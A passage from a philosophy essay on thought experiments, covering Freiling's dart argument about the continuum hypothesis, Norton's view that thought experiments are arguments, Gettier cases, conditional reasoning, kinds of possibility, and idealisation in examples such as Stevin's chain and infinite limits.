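We can also draw each pair of throws as a point in a square, measuring p across and q upwards. The pairs in which p comes before q form a region. Each horizontal line meets this region in only countably many points, while each vertical line lies inside it except at countably many points. The region's area should therefore be 0 if we add up horizontal slices and 1 if we add up vertical ones. By Fubini's theorem, the two sums must agree for any region that has a definite area. So this region has no definite area, and the textbook theory assigns no probability to p coming before q.

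Many mathematicians raised this objection against Freiling. According to Hamkins, Freiling had anticipated it, and replied that our intuition about darts comes before measure theory, the mathematics of length and area, and helped to justify its rules. That is a fair reply, but it seems equally obvious that every region of a square has an area, and this is false in ZFC.

The refutation requires us to stipulate a stronger kind of independence, in which each dart avoids every countable set that the other dart determines, whatever rule links the set to that dart. Freiling's axiom of symmetry follows at once. This stipulation may do more than simply assume that the continuum hypothesis is false, because two equivalent statements can differ in how obvious they are. Many mathematicians believe that every set has a well ordering because it follows from the axiom of choice, which they find more natural,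 although the two are equivalent given the other axioms. Freiling's axiom might likewise be more obvious than the falsity of the continuum hypothesis.

Hamkins reports that many mathematicians, though usually not the more experienced ones, find Freiling's axiom of symmetry natural when they first hear about the darts. They all change their minds when they learn that it is equivalent to the denial of the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists have worked for decades in models where the hypothesis holds and in models where it fails, and they find both acceptable. Hamkins describes a similar reaction to the principle that a smaller set always has fewer subsets. Many mathematicians find it obvious, but nearly all set theorists refuse to adopt it as an axiom because they know many models in which it fails. If people perceived such principles with the mind's eye, it would be odd for specialists to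 lose the ability. Brown could answer that training has prejudiced them, but he would need independent evidence that beginners see better.

### Norton's half of the axiom

Brown claims that the dart argument is not an argument in Norton's sense. It cannot be a deduction from established premises, because the continuum hypothesis is independent of them, and it feels "far too tight" to be inductive. Norton replies that Freiling's axiom can be derived if we add suitable premises to ZFC, and that the story about the darts contains so much vague extra material that such premises may well be in it already.

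Norton then reconstructs the part of the reasoning he thinks can be saved. The chance of hitting a region of a dartboard is proportional to its area, so the chance of hitting infinitely thin wires on the board is zero. A countable set of numbers is like those wires, and picking a number at random is like throwing a dart. So for any fixed x, a randomly chosen y will almost certainly fall outside f(x). This is an informal argument by analogy, which Norton's account permits.

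It shows only that y falls outside f(x), which is half of the axiom. The axiom also requires x to fall outside f(y). Brown infers this from the symmetry of the throws, but Norton points out that the rule f need not respect that symmetry. If f(x) contains x and everything before it in the well ordering, any y outside f(x) must come after x. Then f(y) contains x, so the second half of the axiom fails whenever the first half holds.

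Norton seems right that a deduction from a new premise is still a deduction, but Brown can still ask what makes the new premise reasonable, which is his best question. If picturing the darts could show us that the stronger independence holds, imagination would have given us something that argument did not. Norton gets half of the axiom from real dartboards, so picturing would have to supply the other half, which is the part we have most reason to doubt.

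### One scene, several conclusions

Brown takes his version of the dart thought experiment from the mathematician David Mumford, who has since drawn a different conclusion from it. In *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, Mumford and Friedman (2026) place the throwers so far apart that no light signal could pass between them before both have thrown. Special relativity then does not determine which throw came first, and neither dart can carry information about the other.

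They then imagine infinitely many throwers on different planets. According to the version of Freiling's axiom that they adopt, for any rule that assigns a set of zero length to each infinite sequence of points, there is a sequence of throws x₁, x₂, x₃, ... in which no dart lands in the set assigned to all the others. This contradicts the axiom of choice. We can group together all sequences that agree from some place onwards and use the axiom of choice to pick one representative from each group. Suppose the rule assigns to each sequence the countable set of numbers in its group's representative. Whichever dart we leave out, the remaining darts form a sequence in the same group, so the rule assigns the same set every time. That set contains all but finitely many of the darts, so all but finitely many land in the set assigned to the others.

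Mumford and Friedman keep the dart thought experiment but give up the axiom of choice for uncountable collections. The line then lacks the well ordering that Brown's argument starts from. They consider this a small loss because uncountable choice also has consequences they find incredible. It implies, for example, that if you hide a real number in each of infinitely many boxes, a magician who opens all but one can name the number in the unopened box with probability as close to 1 as you like.

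Their appeal to relativity rules out secret signals between the throwers, but the main objection does not depend on signals. Even if the two darts are completely isolated from each other, there may be no probability that one comes earlier than the other in a well ordering.

Freiling and Brown use the dart thought experiment to reject the continuum hypothesis, and Mumford and Friedman use it to reject uncountable choice. Most set theorists keep the axiom of choice, and Hamkins says they usually tell the story as a warning against naive ideas about measure.

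This history fits Rowbottom's proposal that thought experiments are *argument pumps*, or experiments on hypothetical situations from which people can draw many arguments. His example is Stevin's chain. In one passage Mach assumes that the closed loop stays still, while in another he infers this from the impossibility of perpetual motion. Mach starts with the loop and removes the lower part, whereas Brown starts with the open chain and adds links. It is more natural to say that Mach and Brown gave different arguments about one thought experiment than that each invented a new one.

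Rowbottom adds that real experiments work in the same way. Two uncharged metal plates placed very close together in a vacuum attract each other. Physicists and philosophers accept this result but draw different conclusions from it. Some infer that virtual photons exist, while others, including Rowbottom, treat virtual photons as aids to calculation.

If Rowbottom is right, carrying out a thought experiment is not the same as carrying out one particular argument. Norton could answer that a thought experiment is a family of similar arguments, but Rowbottom says this would be a real change in Norton's position. Norton's claim about justification is unaffected either way. Someone deciding whether to give up the continuum hypothesis or the axiom of choice still has to compare the arguments.

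### Norton's four replies

Most philosophers who think that imagination adds something do not say that it reveals abstract objects. They point to some feature that thought experiments have and arguments supposedly lack, such as vivid pictures or the power to change our concepts. Norton has four standard replies:

- Thought experiments do not have the feature.
- Arguments can have it too.
- It is irrelevant to whether we should believe the result.
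- If the result depended on it, we could not use thought experiments reliably.

Norton argues against the idea that picturing a scene gives us evidence. He imagines an electric motor driving a generator, with the generator's current fed back into the motor and a shiny brass meter showing surplus power. The scene is vivid, but it violates the conservation of energy. Galileo describes a large stone and a small one, but he could equally have described a brick and a pebble, so Norton concludes that the visual details contribute nothing to the result.

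The motor is a good example because it shows that being able to picture something is not enough to make it credible. The point about the stones is weaker, because being able to replace each detail of an imagined scene does not show that we could do without imagining a scene. Similarly, we can print a map in any colour and at many scales, but we may still need a map to find our way.

Imagining could give us access to what Mach called instinctive knowledge, which he thought we use by varying the conditions of an imagined case. We stipulate the conditions, and our expectation of what would happen comes from memory. Norton's second reply is that this stored experience supplies the premises of an argument.

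But people often cannot state such a premise until they have imagined the case. If someone asks how many windows your home has, you will probably picture walking through the rooms and counting. You had seen the windows, so in some sense you knew the answer, but you had no statement such as "the kitchen has two" ready to reason from. Norton can fairly say that your earlier experience justifies the answer, but it is harder for him to claim that you reached it by argument alone, since picturing the rooms gave you the premises.

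Nenad Miščević and Nancy Nersessian explained this kind of thinking using *mental models*, an idea from cognitive science. Suppose a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right. You might arrange the three objects in your mind and read off that the fork is to the left of the knife, instead of reasoning from the sentences. The stipulations determine which objects go where, and your knowledge of space is built into the way you arrange them.

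Norton says that the imagined arrangement is a template with three slots, just as "all Fs are Gs" is, and that using it reliably is using a logic in his very broad sense. This reply succeeds by stretching the word "argument" to cover manipulating a picture. An important difference remains, because deriving the result in words requires the extra premise that if one thing is left of a second and the second is left of a third, then the first is left of the third. The inner picture already places the first left of the third, so you don't need to add that premise.

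Picturing a case is convenient, but it can mislead. At a round table, Ann can sit to the left of Bob, Bob to the left of Cal, and Cal to the left of Ann. Someone who pictured them in a row would wrongly conclude that Cal could not be to the left of Ann, and might never notice that they had assumed a row. Norton's advice to write out the premises is most useful in cases like this, even if nobody thinks that way at first.

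### When the concepts have to change

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that some thought experiments teach scientists about their own concepts. Norton reports Kuhn's example of Galileo forcing Aristotelians to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant. Suppose one runner starts quickly and tires, while another starts slowly and speeds up, and they finish together. Which was faster? Someone with a single notion of "faster" will want to give more than one answer. The race is ordinary and we could easily watch one like it, so the thinker needs no new data. The stipulation describes a case where two tests for speed that usually agree give different results.

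Gendler developed this idea, arguing that the imagined case can guide us to the right revision when a contradiction alone would leave several possible. Readers ask themselves what they would say or expect in the situation, and so help to construct the answer. Norton objects that the guidance may be bad. In his rod and slot example, readers feel drawn to reject length contraction, but the mistake is an assumption about symmetry. He also asks how people can tell whether they have reached new concepts well if they reach them by something other than argument.

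Norton also holds that arguments can change concepts. Russell's paradox takes only a few lines to state, and it made mathematicians rethink what a set is. Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete showed that truth in arithmetic cannot simply mean provability. Both arguments exposed a faulty concept, but Russell's contradiction did not settle which new concept mathematicians should adopt, and Norton accepts that this is true of contradictions in general. In the race example, nobody can write out the argument clearly before separating the two meanings of "faster". An argument can then show that the distinction is consistent and useful, though it may not be how anyone came to draw it.

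Norton first replies that many thought experiments do not reform anyone's concepts, and that some merely derive a result within a theory. This reply is weak. It shows that Kuhn and Gendler have not explained every thought experiment, but Norton claims that *all* thought experiments are arguments, so a single counterexample would refute him.

### Imagination as a trained skill

Timothy Williamson gives imagination a more ordinary role, which Irikefe (2022) describes and criticises in *The epistemology of thought experiments without exceptionalist ingredients*. For example, a rock rolls down a hill and stops at a bush. To judge whether it would otherwise have ended up in the lake, we imagine the slope without the bush and let the scene continue. We do not usually calculate, and we may be unable to list any premises. Williamson thinks this ability is moderately reliable and that we could not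 manage without it.

The knowledge comes from practice, as it did for the hiker who pictured jumping across a stream. Past experience affects what we find natural to imagine, but Williamson denies that it is evidence for the judgment, so he calls the result "armchair" knowledge rather than fully a priori or fully empirical. The stipulation changes one thing, such as the bush, and the thinker keeps the rest of the scene as it would normally be.

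Norton's fourth reply is that such a process would be unreliable unless it were an argument. This is unconvincing for rocks and bushes. We can test someone's predictions of where rocks would roll without certain bushes by removing the bushes and watching, and a good record would give us reason to trust her next prediction. Norton accepts that a good record could justify trusting an oracle, and objects only that thought experiments as a whole have a poor record. But someone who is good at predicting where rocks roll may be bad at predicting what happens to rods moving near the speed of light. Nobody has any practice with darts that hit a single point, so his objection is strongest where the stipulation takes us furthest from what we have practised.

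Irikefe doubts that even everyday skill is good enough for philosophy. When we imagine ourselves in someone else's position, we tend to project our own knowledge onto them. An ability that serves us well in daily life can also be unsuitable for building theories. Most people's sense of how objects move helps them catch a ball but would make a poor basis for physics.

He also criticises Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen's different argument view of thought experiments in philosophy. Norton looks for premises that may be unstated, whereas Deutsch and Cappelen say philosophers accept a verdict about a case because of the reasons its author gives in the text. Their main example comes from Edmund Gettier. Smith has heard from a company's president that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.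 In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he does not seem to know it, so knowledge must be more than justified true belief.

Gettier did give a reason, which is that the belief is true because of the coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's. Deutsch thinks that we know the verdict by accepting this reason. Irikefe replies that philosophers accepted the verdict almost immediately but disagreed for years about what the reason was. Some at first took Gettier to mean that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. If knowing the verdict required understanding his reason, many of those who agreed with him would not have known that he was right. Irikefe adds that the case would be just as convincing without the sentence that gives the reason.

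This objection does less damage to Norton, who could reconstruct the case with the unstated premise that a person in Smith's position would not know. But that premise is the verdict itself, so it still needs justification. Irikefe argues that a trained responsiveness to reasons can justify it, and he models this responsiveness on Aristotle's account of virtue. Throughout our lives, we judge whether colleagues, witnesses and friends know what they claim to know, and other people correct us when we judge badly. If this practice has made us good judges of knowledge, we can be justified in saying that Smith does not know, even if we did not infer it from anything.

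## What can be inferred from a stipulated premise

Several common ways of reasoning from a stipulated premise end in an unconditional conclusion, even though nobody offers evidence for the premise. Stevin's result, however, seems to be conditional, since it says that the chain stays at rest if the slopes have no friction.

### Keeping the "if" and losing it

In a *conditional proof*, we assume something, work out what follows from it and our other beliefs, and conclude that if the assumption held, the result would too. Suppose the moon were twice as far away. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Earth would pull on the moon a quarter as hard. We may conclude that *if* the moon were twice as far away, the Earth would pull on it a quarter as hard.

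Logicians say that moving the assumption into the "if" part of a conditional *discharges* it, meaning that the conclusion, which is now the whole conditional, no longer depends on it. A person who asserts the conditional is not assuming anything about where the moon is. She still relies on the law of gravity, which she did not stipulate, and if the law is wrong, her conditional may be wrong too.

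In a *proof by contradiction*, we reject an assumption because it leads to a contradiction. Suppose there is a largest whole number. Adding one to it gives a larger whole number, which contradicts the assumption. So there is no largest whole number, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. When we also use other premises, as Galileo did with falling bodies, we can reject the assumption only if we trust those premises more than we trust the assumption.

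Stevin's argument uses both reductio and conditional proof. He assumed that the loop slides, derived perpetual motion, and rejected the assumption. He also assumed that the slopes have no friction, but he found no contradiction to attribute to that assumption, so his conclusion remains conditional on it. To find out whether a result is conditional, we have to check whether each assumption was rejected or kept.

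Mathematicians often reason about an arbitrary case. Let n be any odd number. Then n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

so n² is odd too. We used nothing about n except that it is odd, so the result holds for every odd number. If we had also relied on n being prime, we would have shown it only for odd primes. We could still write the result with an "if" (if a number is odd, its square is odd), but plenty of numbers are odd, and we have learned something about all of them. Einstein's rotating disk works in the same way, since his reasoning applies to anything that rotates uniformly.

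Evidence for a stipulated premise can also turn a conditional conclusion into an unconditional one. Suppose town planners imagine the river rising by four metres and work out that the water would flood the hospital. If a gauge upstream later shows that a four-metre rise is on its way, they can conclude that the hospital will flood. Their earlier reasoning saves time, but they need the gauge to learn that the river is rising. If their reasoning is correct and the hospital stays dry, they can also conclude that the river did not rise by four metres.

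### One possible case against a claim of necessity

A hypothetical case can refute a claim about what *must* be so, even if the case never happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roy Sorensen proposed in 1992 that every thought experiment is one of two kinds. A *necessity refuter* shows that something a theory rules out as impossible is possible. A *possibility refuter* shows that things we took to be possible together are not.

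The encyclopedia's example of a possibility refuter is the question of whether an all-powerful God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either God cannot make such a stone, or God can make one but could not lift it, so it seems that nobody could have the power to do everything. This is a proof by contradiction, and it does not require anyone to believe that such a stone is possible. A believer can reply that "a stone that an all-powerful being cannot lift" does not describe anything, so being unable to make one is not a weakness.

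The best-known necessity refuters come from Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which attacks the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Besides the story about ten coins, Gettier told one in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but again it is true only by luck.

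The argument does not require Smith to exist. The theory implies that justified true belief without knowledge is *impossible*, so a single possible example refutes it, and the conclusion that the theory is false is unconditional. The argument does require that the story could happen. This is easy to grant because we could easily bring about such a case in real life, as Malmgren (2011) points out in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*.

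Gettier also derived Smith's justification from two principles and the details of the story, rather than simply stipulating it. The first principle is that people can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that as well. Malmgren observes that standard descriptions of such cases do not specify whether the belief is justified or counts as knowledge. If Gettier had just told us to imagine a man with justified true belief but no knowledge, he would have given us no reason to think that such a man is possible.

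It can be hard to tell whether a less familiar scenario is possible. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, suggests that we adjust our picture of the world to fit the story and see whether we can build a consistent model. If we can, the scenario is possible, and if we cannot, it is not. In practice, though, we often know only that we have not found a contradiction yet. Mathematicians who believed that every description picks out a set were in this position until Russell found his paradox.

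### What the story leaves out

Philosophers have disagreed for about twenty years over the main premise of Gettier's argument. Malmgren uses a simpler version of the Ford case. Smith has seen Jones drive a Ford to work and remembers that Jones always drove one in the past. He concludes that Jones owns a Ford, and therefore that someone in his office does. But somebody stole Jones's Ford, and he now drives a rented one. Brown, who works in the same office, does own a Ford.

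Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argued that we should not state the premise as "necessarily, anyone in Smith's situation has a justified true belief without knowledge", because the story leaves too much open. For example, the story allows that Smith has good reason to think he hallucinates people driving Fords and misremembers their cars, in which case his belief would not be justified. It also allows that a reliable colleague has told him that someone in the office owns a Ford, in which case he would know it.

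Gettier filled one such gap by saying that Smith was "totally ignorant" of where Brown was. No author can fill every gap, but readers understand the story anyway.

Williamson preferred the weaker premise that if someone *were* in Smith's situation, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge. We judge this with the same everyday ability we use to judge where a rock would have rolled if it had not hit a bush. Far-fetched possibilities usually do not matter to such judgments. For example, "If I dropped this glass, it would break" can be true even though an acrobat could conceivably leap in and catch it.

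Malmgren replies by imagining that she discovers her uncle Smith, who fits the description exactly but also has good reason to distrust his eyes and his memory about Fords. Someone would then be in Smith's situation without a justified belief, so Williamson's premise would be false. But nobody who heard about uncle Smith would take back their verdict on the original story. Williamson accepts that the verdict would be false in this case and thinks we refuse to withdraw it because people hate admitting mistakes. Malmgren finds this explanation ad hoc, and she seems right. If we may ignore far-fetched readings because the author did not mean them, we may ignore uncle Smith for the same reason.

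Ichikawa and Jarvis (2009), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, point out an odd consequence of Williamson's view. Suppose that a teacher convinces her students with a Gettier story while, unknown to them, someone like uncle Smith exists. The students have then inferred a true conclusion from a false premise, so they have a justified true belief that knowledge is not justified true belief, but they do not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition* mentions another objection, that Williamson's premise is only contingently true, so anyone who knows it must rely on experience.

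Ichikawa and Jarvis instead distinguish the text from the story. Readers assume that a professor in a story has two eyes and is not a wizard, even if the text doesn't mention it, and they fill in the details of Smith's office in the same way. If Smith's situation includes everything that is true in the story, we can again say that anyone in it *necessarily* lacks knowledge. *Getting Gettier Straight* reaches a similar result from theories of how people interpret language, and argues that readers do not need to be experts on knowledge to find the intended interpretation.

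Malmgren herself proposes that the verdict on the story is only that someone could fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge. Uncle Smith does not refute this, because other people could fit the description in the ordinary way. But it is unclear how we come to believe that such a case is possible. We seem to need the further thought that *if* the story happened in the ordinary way, Smith would not know. Ichikawa and Jarvis say much the same about a similar suggestion from Ernest Sosa.

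Another option, which Richard Heck suggested to Ichikawa and Jarvis, is that people in Smith's situation *typically* have justified true belief without knowledge. This could be true despite exceptions, just as "fire engines are red" is true though some are green. Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, rejects Malmgren's proposal and revises Williamson's in a similar way, by asking what the scenario would normally be enough for. This seems the most natural reading, since it lets people keep the verdict after meeting uncle Smith without claiming that it holds in every case.

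Gettier's refutation works on any of these views, because he needs only one suitable way of filling in the story. An incomplete story is a bigger problem when someone uses it to say what *would* happen. The planners' conditional, for example, doesn't specify whether anyone has closed the flood barrier. If a closed barrier would keep the hospital dry, the planners have shown only that a four-metre rise *could* flood it. To conclude that it would, they must stipulate that the barrier is open, show that the barrier makes no difference, or have evidence that nobody is likely to close it.

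### Conditionals that teach us nothing

We might try to repair an incomplete story by adding that nothing happens to spoil the result. Malmgren considers such a repair for the Gettier case. On this repair, the author intended only situations in which nothing undermines Smith's justification and Smith does not know that someone in the office owns a Ford. The premise then amounts to little more than the claim that people who have a justified true belief without knowledge have a justified true belief without knowledge, which we can learn without a thought experiment.

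The planners would make the same mistake if they stipulated that the river rises *enough to flood the hospital*. It would then follow that the hospital floods, whatever the river and the hospital are like, so they could not use the result to decide where to put sandbags. The claim that a *four-metre* rise would flood the hospital could have been false, and they had to know how high the hospital stands to learn that it was true.

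In *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, a response to Norton's work on possibility, Gyenis (2025) uses a stricter standard. He counts a result as trivial whenever it follows deductively from the hypothesis and our evidence, because we have then in effect assumed it. This suits his purpose of finding cases where induction contributes to the result, but it would be a poor test of whether we can learn from a conditional. Einstein's conclusion about the rotating disk follows deductively from his premises, yet Petzold believed the opposite. Even a conditional that is true purely by definition can be informative if the reasoning is long enough, as in much of mathematics.

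A conditional with an impossible antecedent may be worthless for a different reason. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. We can therefore prove that if there is a largest whole number, it is even, and also that if there is one, it is odd, but we learn nothing about evenness from either proof.

The standard theory of "what would happen if" conditionals also counts a conditional with an impossible premise as true, whatever its conclusion. Roughly, "if S were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the possible situations most like ours in which S is true. If S is impossible, there are no such situations, so there are none in which C is false.

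Some philosophers reject this part of the theory because they think some conditionals of this kind are false, such as "if there were a largest whole number, cows would fly". But they have to say which ones are true, and a thought experimenter cannot assume that her own is true. On either view, it is better to discover that the stipulation is impossible than to keep working out its consequences.

Stevin's frictionless slope is not impossible in this sense, though we do not expect to find one. It is consistent with the laws of mechanics, so we can use them to infer that the chain stays still without also being able to infer that it moves.

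### Possible in what sense?

Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, accepts only two kinds of possibility. Something is *logically possible* relative to a body of evidence if we cannot deduce a contradiction from the two together. It is *empirically possible* if the evidence gives it positive support. For example, the results of some coin tosses are consistent with dinosaurs having once lived, but do not support it. If those results were our only evidence, it would be logically possible that dinosaurs lived, but not empirically possible.

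Norton denies that ignorance alone can make anything empirically possible. We often call something possible when we mean only that nothing we know rules it out. Someone who knows nothing about a locked box may say in this sense that it could contain a diamond. To call a diamond empirically possible, she would need some evidence for it, such as having found the box in a jeweller's shop.

What is possible also depends on which evidence we include. Relative to everything we know, the Earth could not have two moons, because we know that it has one. If we set aside this fact and others connected with it, two moons become possible. We could also ask about an Earth-like planet around a distant star, whose moons nobody has counted. When we accept a stipulation, we often set aside some of what we know and reason from the rest. Norton calls a possibility *hypothetical* if its support includes something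 that goes beyond our experience but is consistent with it, and *counterfactual* if its support includes something that contradicts our experience.

Norton says that physical possibilities are empirical possibilities. Gyenis argues that this cannot be right if "physically possible" has its usual meaning in philosophy, which is roughly "consistent with the laws of physics". Consistency is enough only for what Norton calls logical possibility. For example, general relativity allows a completely empty universe. But our evidence for general relativity includes facts about laboratories and the people in them, so that evidence cannot also support the claim that the universe is empty.

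Gyenis also imagines a partner asleep in bed. According to quantum mechanics, there is an extremely small but non-zero probability that in two seconds the partner will be levitating above the bed. This is physically possible, but we have overwhelming evidence that it will not happen. So showing that a scenario breaks no law of physics does not by itself give us any reason to expect it.

He therefore separates how strongly a hypothesis supports a conclusion from how strongly our evidence supports the hypothesis. If there is a stone ball on a slope on Mars, we have good reason to think it will roll down, and nothing about the hypothesis is far-fetched. In Norton's dome example, Newton's laws allow a point-like ball resting on top of a specially shaped dome to start rolling at any moment without a cause. The conclusion is well supported if we grant the hypothesis, but we have compelling evidence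 that no such ball and dome exist. Gyenis puts the ball on Mars at the top of a scale of hypotheses and the dome at the bottom. Between them are hypotheses that our evidence does not bear on and, below those, ones that it makes unlikely.

The kind of possibility a thought experiment needs depends on its conclusion. Gettier's case only had to be possible, and his argument would be just as good if nobody had ever been in the position it describes. By contrast, planners deciding whether to move patients away from a river need to know how likely the river is to rise.

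### From a conditional to a probability

Norton denies that we can always measure evidential support with probabilities. Where we can, it is easy to calculate how much a conditional tells us. Write S for the stipulation and C for the conclusion. The conclusion can be true along with the stipulation or without it, so

P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S).

The last term cannot be negative, and therefore

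P(C) ≥ P(C given S) × P(S).

Suppose a four-metre rise has a 0.05 probability this year and would certainly flood the hospital. It follows only that P(C), the probability that the hospital floods this year, is at least 0.05. It could be as high as 1, because the hospital might flood for another reason, such as a burst water main.

To narrow this range, the planners have to find out how likely a flood is without the four-metre rise. If that probability is 0.1, the total probability of a flood is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.145. If it is 0.9, the total is 0.905. They can't learn which of these is closer to the truth by studying the original scenario.

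If a four-metre rise has only a 0.8 probability of flooding the hospital, the minimum falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The maximum falls to 0.99, because the hospital might still flood in all the cases where the river does not rise that far.

A convincing scenario can lead us to mistake the probability of its conclusion given the stipulated premise, P(C given S), for the probability of the conclusion itself, P(C). The first may be close to 1 even when the second is low. When we stipulate that the river rises, we treat P(S) as 1 while we work through the scenario, so we have to restore its real value before estimating P(C).

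P(C given S) is a much better guide to whether S supports C than the probability of the conditional "if S, then C". Logicians often count the conditional as false only when S is true and C is false. On this reading, if S has a probability of 0.05, the conditional has a probability of at least 0.95 whatever C is. For example, if the river has a 5% chance of rising by four metres, it is at least 95% probable that if the river rises by four metres, it will run dry.

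We can also use the inequality to limit how probable the stipulation is. If P(C given S) is not zero, then

P(S) ≤ P(C) / P(C given S).

Suppose the planners have good evidence that the hospital's total risk of flooding this year is only 0.02. If a four-metre rise would certainly flood the hospital, such a rise cannot have a probability of 0.05, so the planners must have made a mistake somewhere. In the extreme case, which is the probabilistic counterpart of a proof by contradiction, C has a probability of 0 but would certainly follow from S, so S must also have a probability of 0.

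## When a perfect case tells us about imperfect ones

Nobody expects to find a slope with no friction. If we give Stevin's stipulation, S, a probability of 0, then P(C given S) × P(S) is also 0, and we learn only that his conclusion, C, has a probability of at least 0. Yet his rule about weights on slopes works well on real slopes if they are smooth enough. This must be because slopes with little friction behave much as a frictionless one would, not because the stipulation might be true. But some perfect cases are nothing like the nearly perfect ones.

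### Leaving out, asserting and replacing

A description of Stevin's chain can omit its colour without being false. Leaving out a factor in this way is *abstraction*. Stevin could not treat friction like colour, because a chain on a rough slope might stay still only because friction held it. He had to assert that there was no friction, which is false of every real slope. Philosophers usually call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*. A conclusion that abstracts from colour applies directly to chains of every colour, but we need a further reason to apply a conclusion about frictionless slopes to real ones. This is easy to overlook because "ignoring friction" can mean either not mentioning friction or asserting that there is none.

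Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses the terms more strictly. For him, an *approximation* is an inexact description of the real system. An *idealisation* is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. His example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium. If resistance is proportional to speed, its speed after time t is

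v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + ...,

where g and k again stand for gravity's acceleration and the resistance. When k is small, the first term is almost exactly right early in the fall. Someone who writes v = gt for this body is using an approximation. Someone who imagines another body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, is using an idealisation.

We can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the second system, but we cannot always do the reverse. A colony of bacteria that keeps doubling grows only roughly exponentially, because the number of bacteria must be whole. The fit improves as the colony grows, but a colony of infinitely many bacteria would not fit perfectly, because the formula would then reduce to infinity equals infinity.

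Whether a second system is a good stand-in also depends on what we want to know. Norton observes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats. The vacuum has similar limits as a stand-in. If k is 0.01 per second, gt overstates the body's speed by only 1% after two seconds but by about 58% after 100 seconds. Under constant gravity, the body also has a top speed in any resisting medium of this kind, however thin, but not in a vacuum.

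### Putting the friction back

Stevin relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but this premise needs careful wording without friction. A loop of chain pushed round a frictionless prism would keep going forever, because nothing would slow it down. Stevin instead has to rule out a loop that starts by itself and speeds up with every turn. No weight descends overall as the loop turns, so nothing could supply the extra motion. In modern terms, such a loop would violate the conservation of energy.

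Friction explains why wheels run down, so their stopping is not quite the right evidence for the premise. Better evidence is that nobody has ever made an unpowered wheel smooth enough to drive a mill. If the slopes did pull the loop round, a little friction would only weaken the effect, and such machines would work.

We can check Stevin's rule by putting some friction back. Suppose the two slopes are 4 metres and 3 metres long and meet at a right angle at the top. A block rests on each slope, and a cord runs freely over the top to join them. According to Stevin's rule, they balance when the block on the long slope weighs 4/3, or about 1.333, times as much as the other. On rough slopes, friction can hold the blocks still over a range of ratios. Write μ for the *coefficient of friction*, the greatest friction a slope can exert on a block divided by the force pressing the two together. Adding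 up the forces along each slope gives a range from

(0.8 − 0.6μ) / (0.6 + 0.8μ) to (0.8 + 0.6μ) / (0.6 − 0.8μ).

| Friction coefficient μ | Lowest ratio at which the blocks stay still | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.088 | 1.654 |
| 0.01 | 1.306 | 1.361 |
| 0.001 | 1.331 | 1.336 |
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The range narrows toward Stevin's value as the friction shrinks, so we can trust the rule on very smooth slopes. The rule can fail on rougher ones. With μ at 0.1, for example, it implies that blocks at a ratio of 1.5 will slide, but they will not. The chain itself is a safer case because the weights of its two parts are always in the ratio 4 to 3, which lies inside the range however rough the slopes are. A chain at rest therefore stays at rest on any of them.

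### Shapes that stretch without end

Thinkers often reach a perfect case by taking a limit, which means increasing or decreasing some quantity without end. Norton separates the *limit property*, the value a property approaches along the way, from the *limit system*, the thing we would have at the end if there were one. He illustrates the difference with three shapes.

The first is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with half a ball on each end. If the cylinder has length a, the capsule's ratio of surface to volume is

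(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3).

A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with a hemisphere on each end, has a ratio of surface area to volume of about 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100. The ratio approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

Now stretch a ball of radius 1 in one direction only, so that it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid. It too seems to turn into an infinite cylinder of radius 1. But its volume is 4πa/3, where a is now half its length, and its surface approaches π²a, so the ratio approaches

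π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4,

or about 2.36. The infinite cylinder's ratio is still 2, so it is a poor guide to any long ellipsoid. The two shapes differ because a capsule's rounded ends stay the same size and matter less and less as it grows, whereas an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Halfway from the middle to the tip, its radius is about 0.87 however far we stretch it.

Norton's remaining shape is a ball that grows equally in all directions. Its ratio of surface to volume is 3/r, where r is its radius, and this approaches 0 as r increases. But there is no infinite ball to have a ratio of 0, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart. We can still say that very large balls have a ratio close to 0, which is an approximation without an idealisation.

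Physicists' ideal processes can have the same defect. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, considers heat passing from a hotter body to a colder one. If their temperatures are 10 and 9 on an absolute scale, passing 100 units of heat creates 1.11 units of entropy. If the difference is only 0.01, the same heat takes 100 times as long to pass and creates about 0.01 units. Textbooks also describe a *reversible* transfer, in which the heat passes between bodies at the same temperature and creates no entropy. But no heat passes between bodies at the same temperature, however long we wait, so nothing could fit this description exactly, though it is an excellent approximation of very slow transfers.

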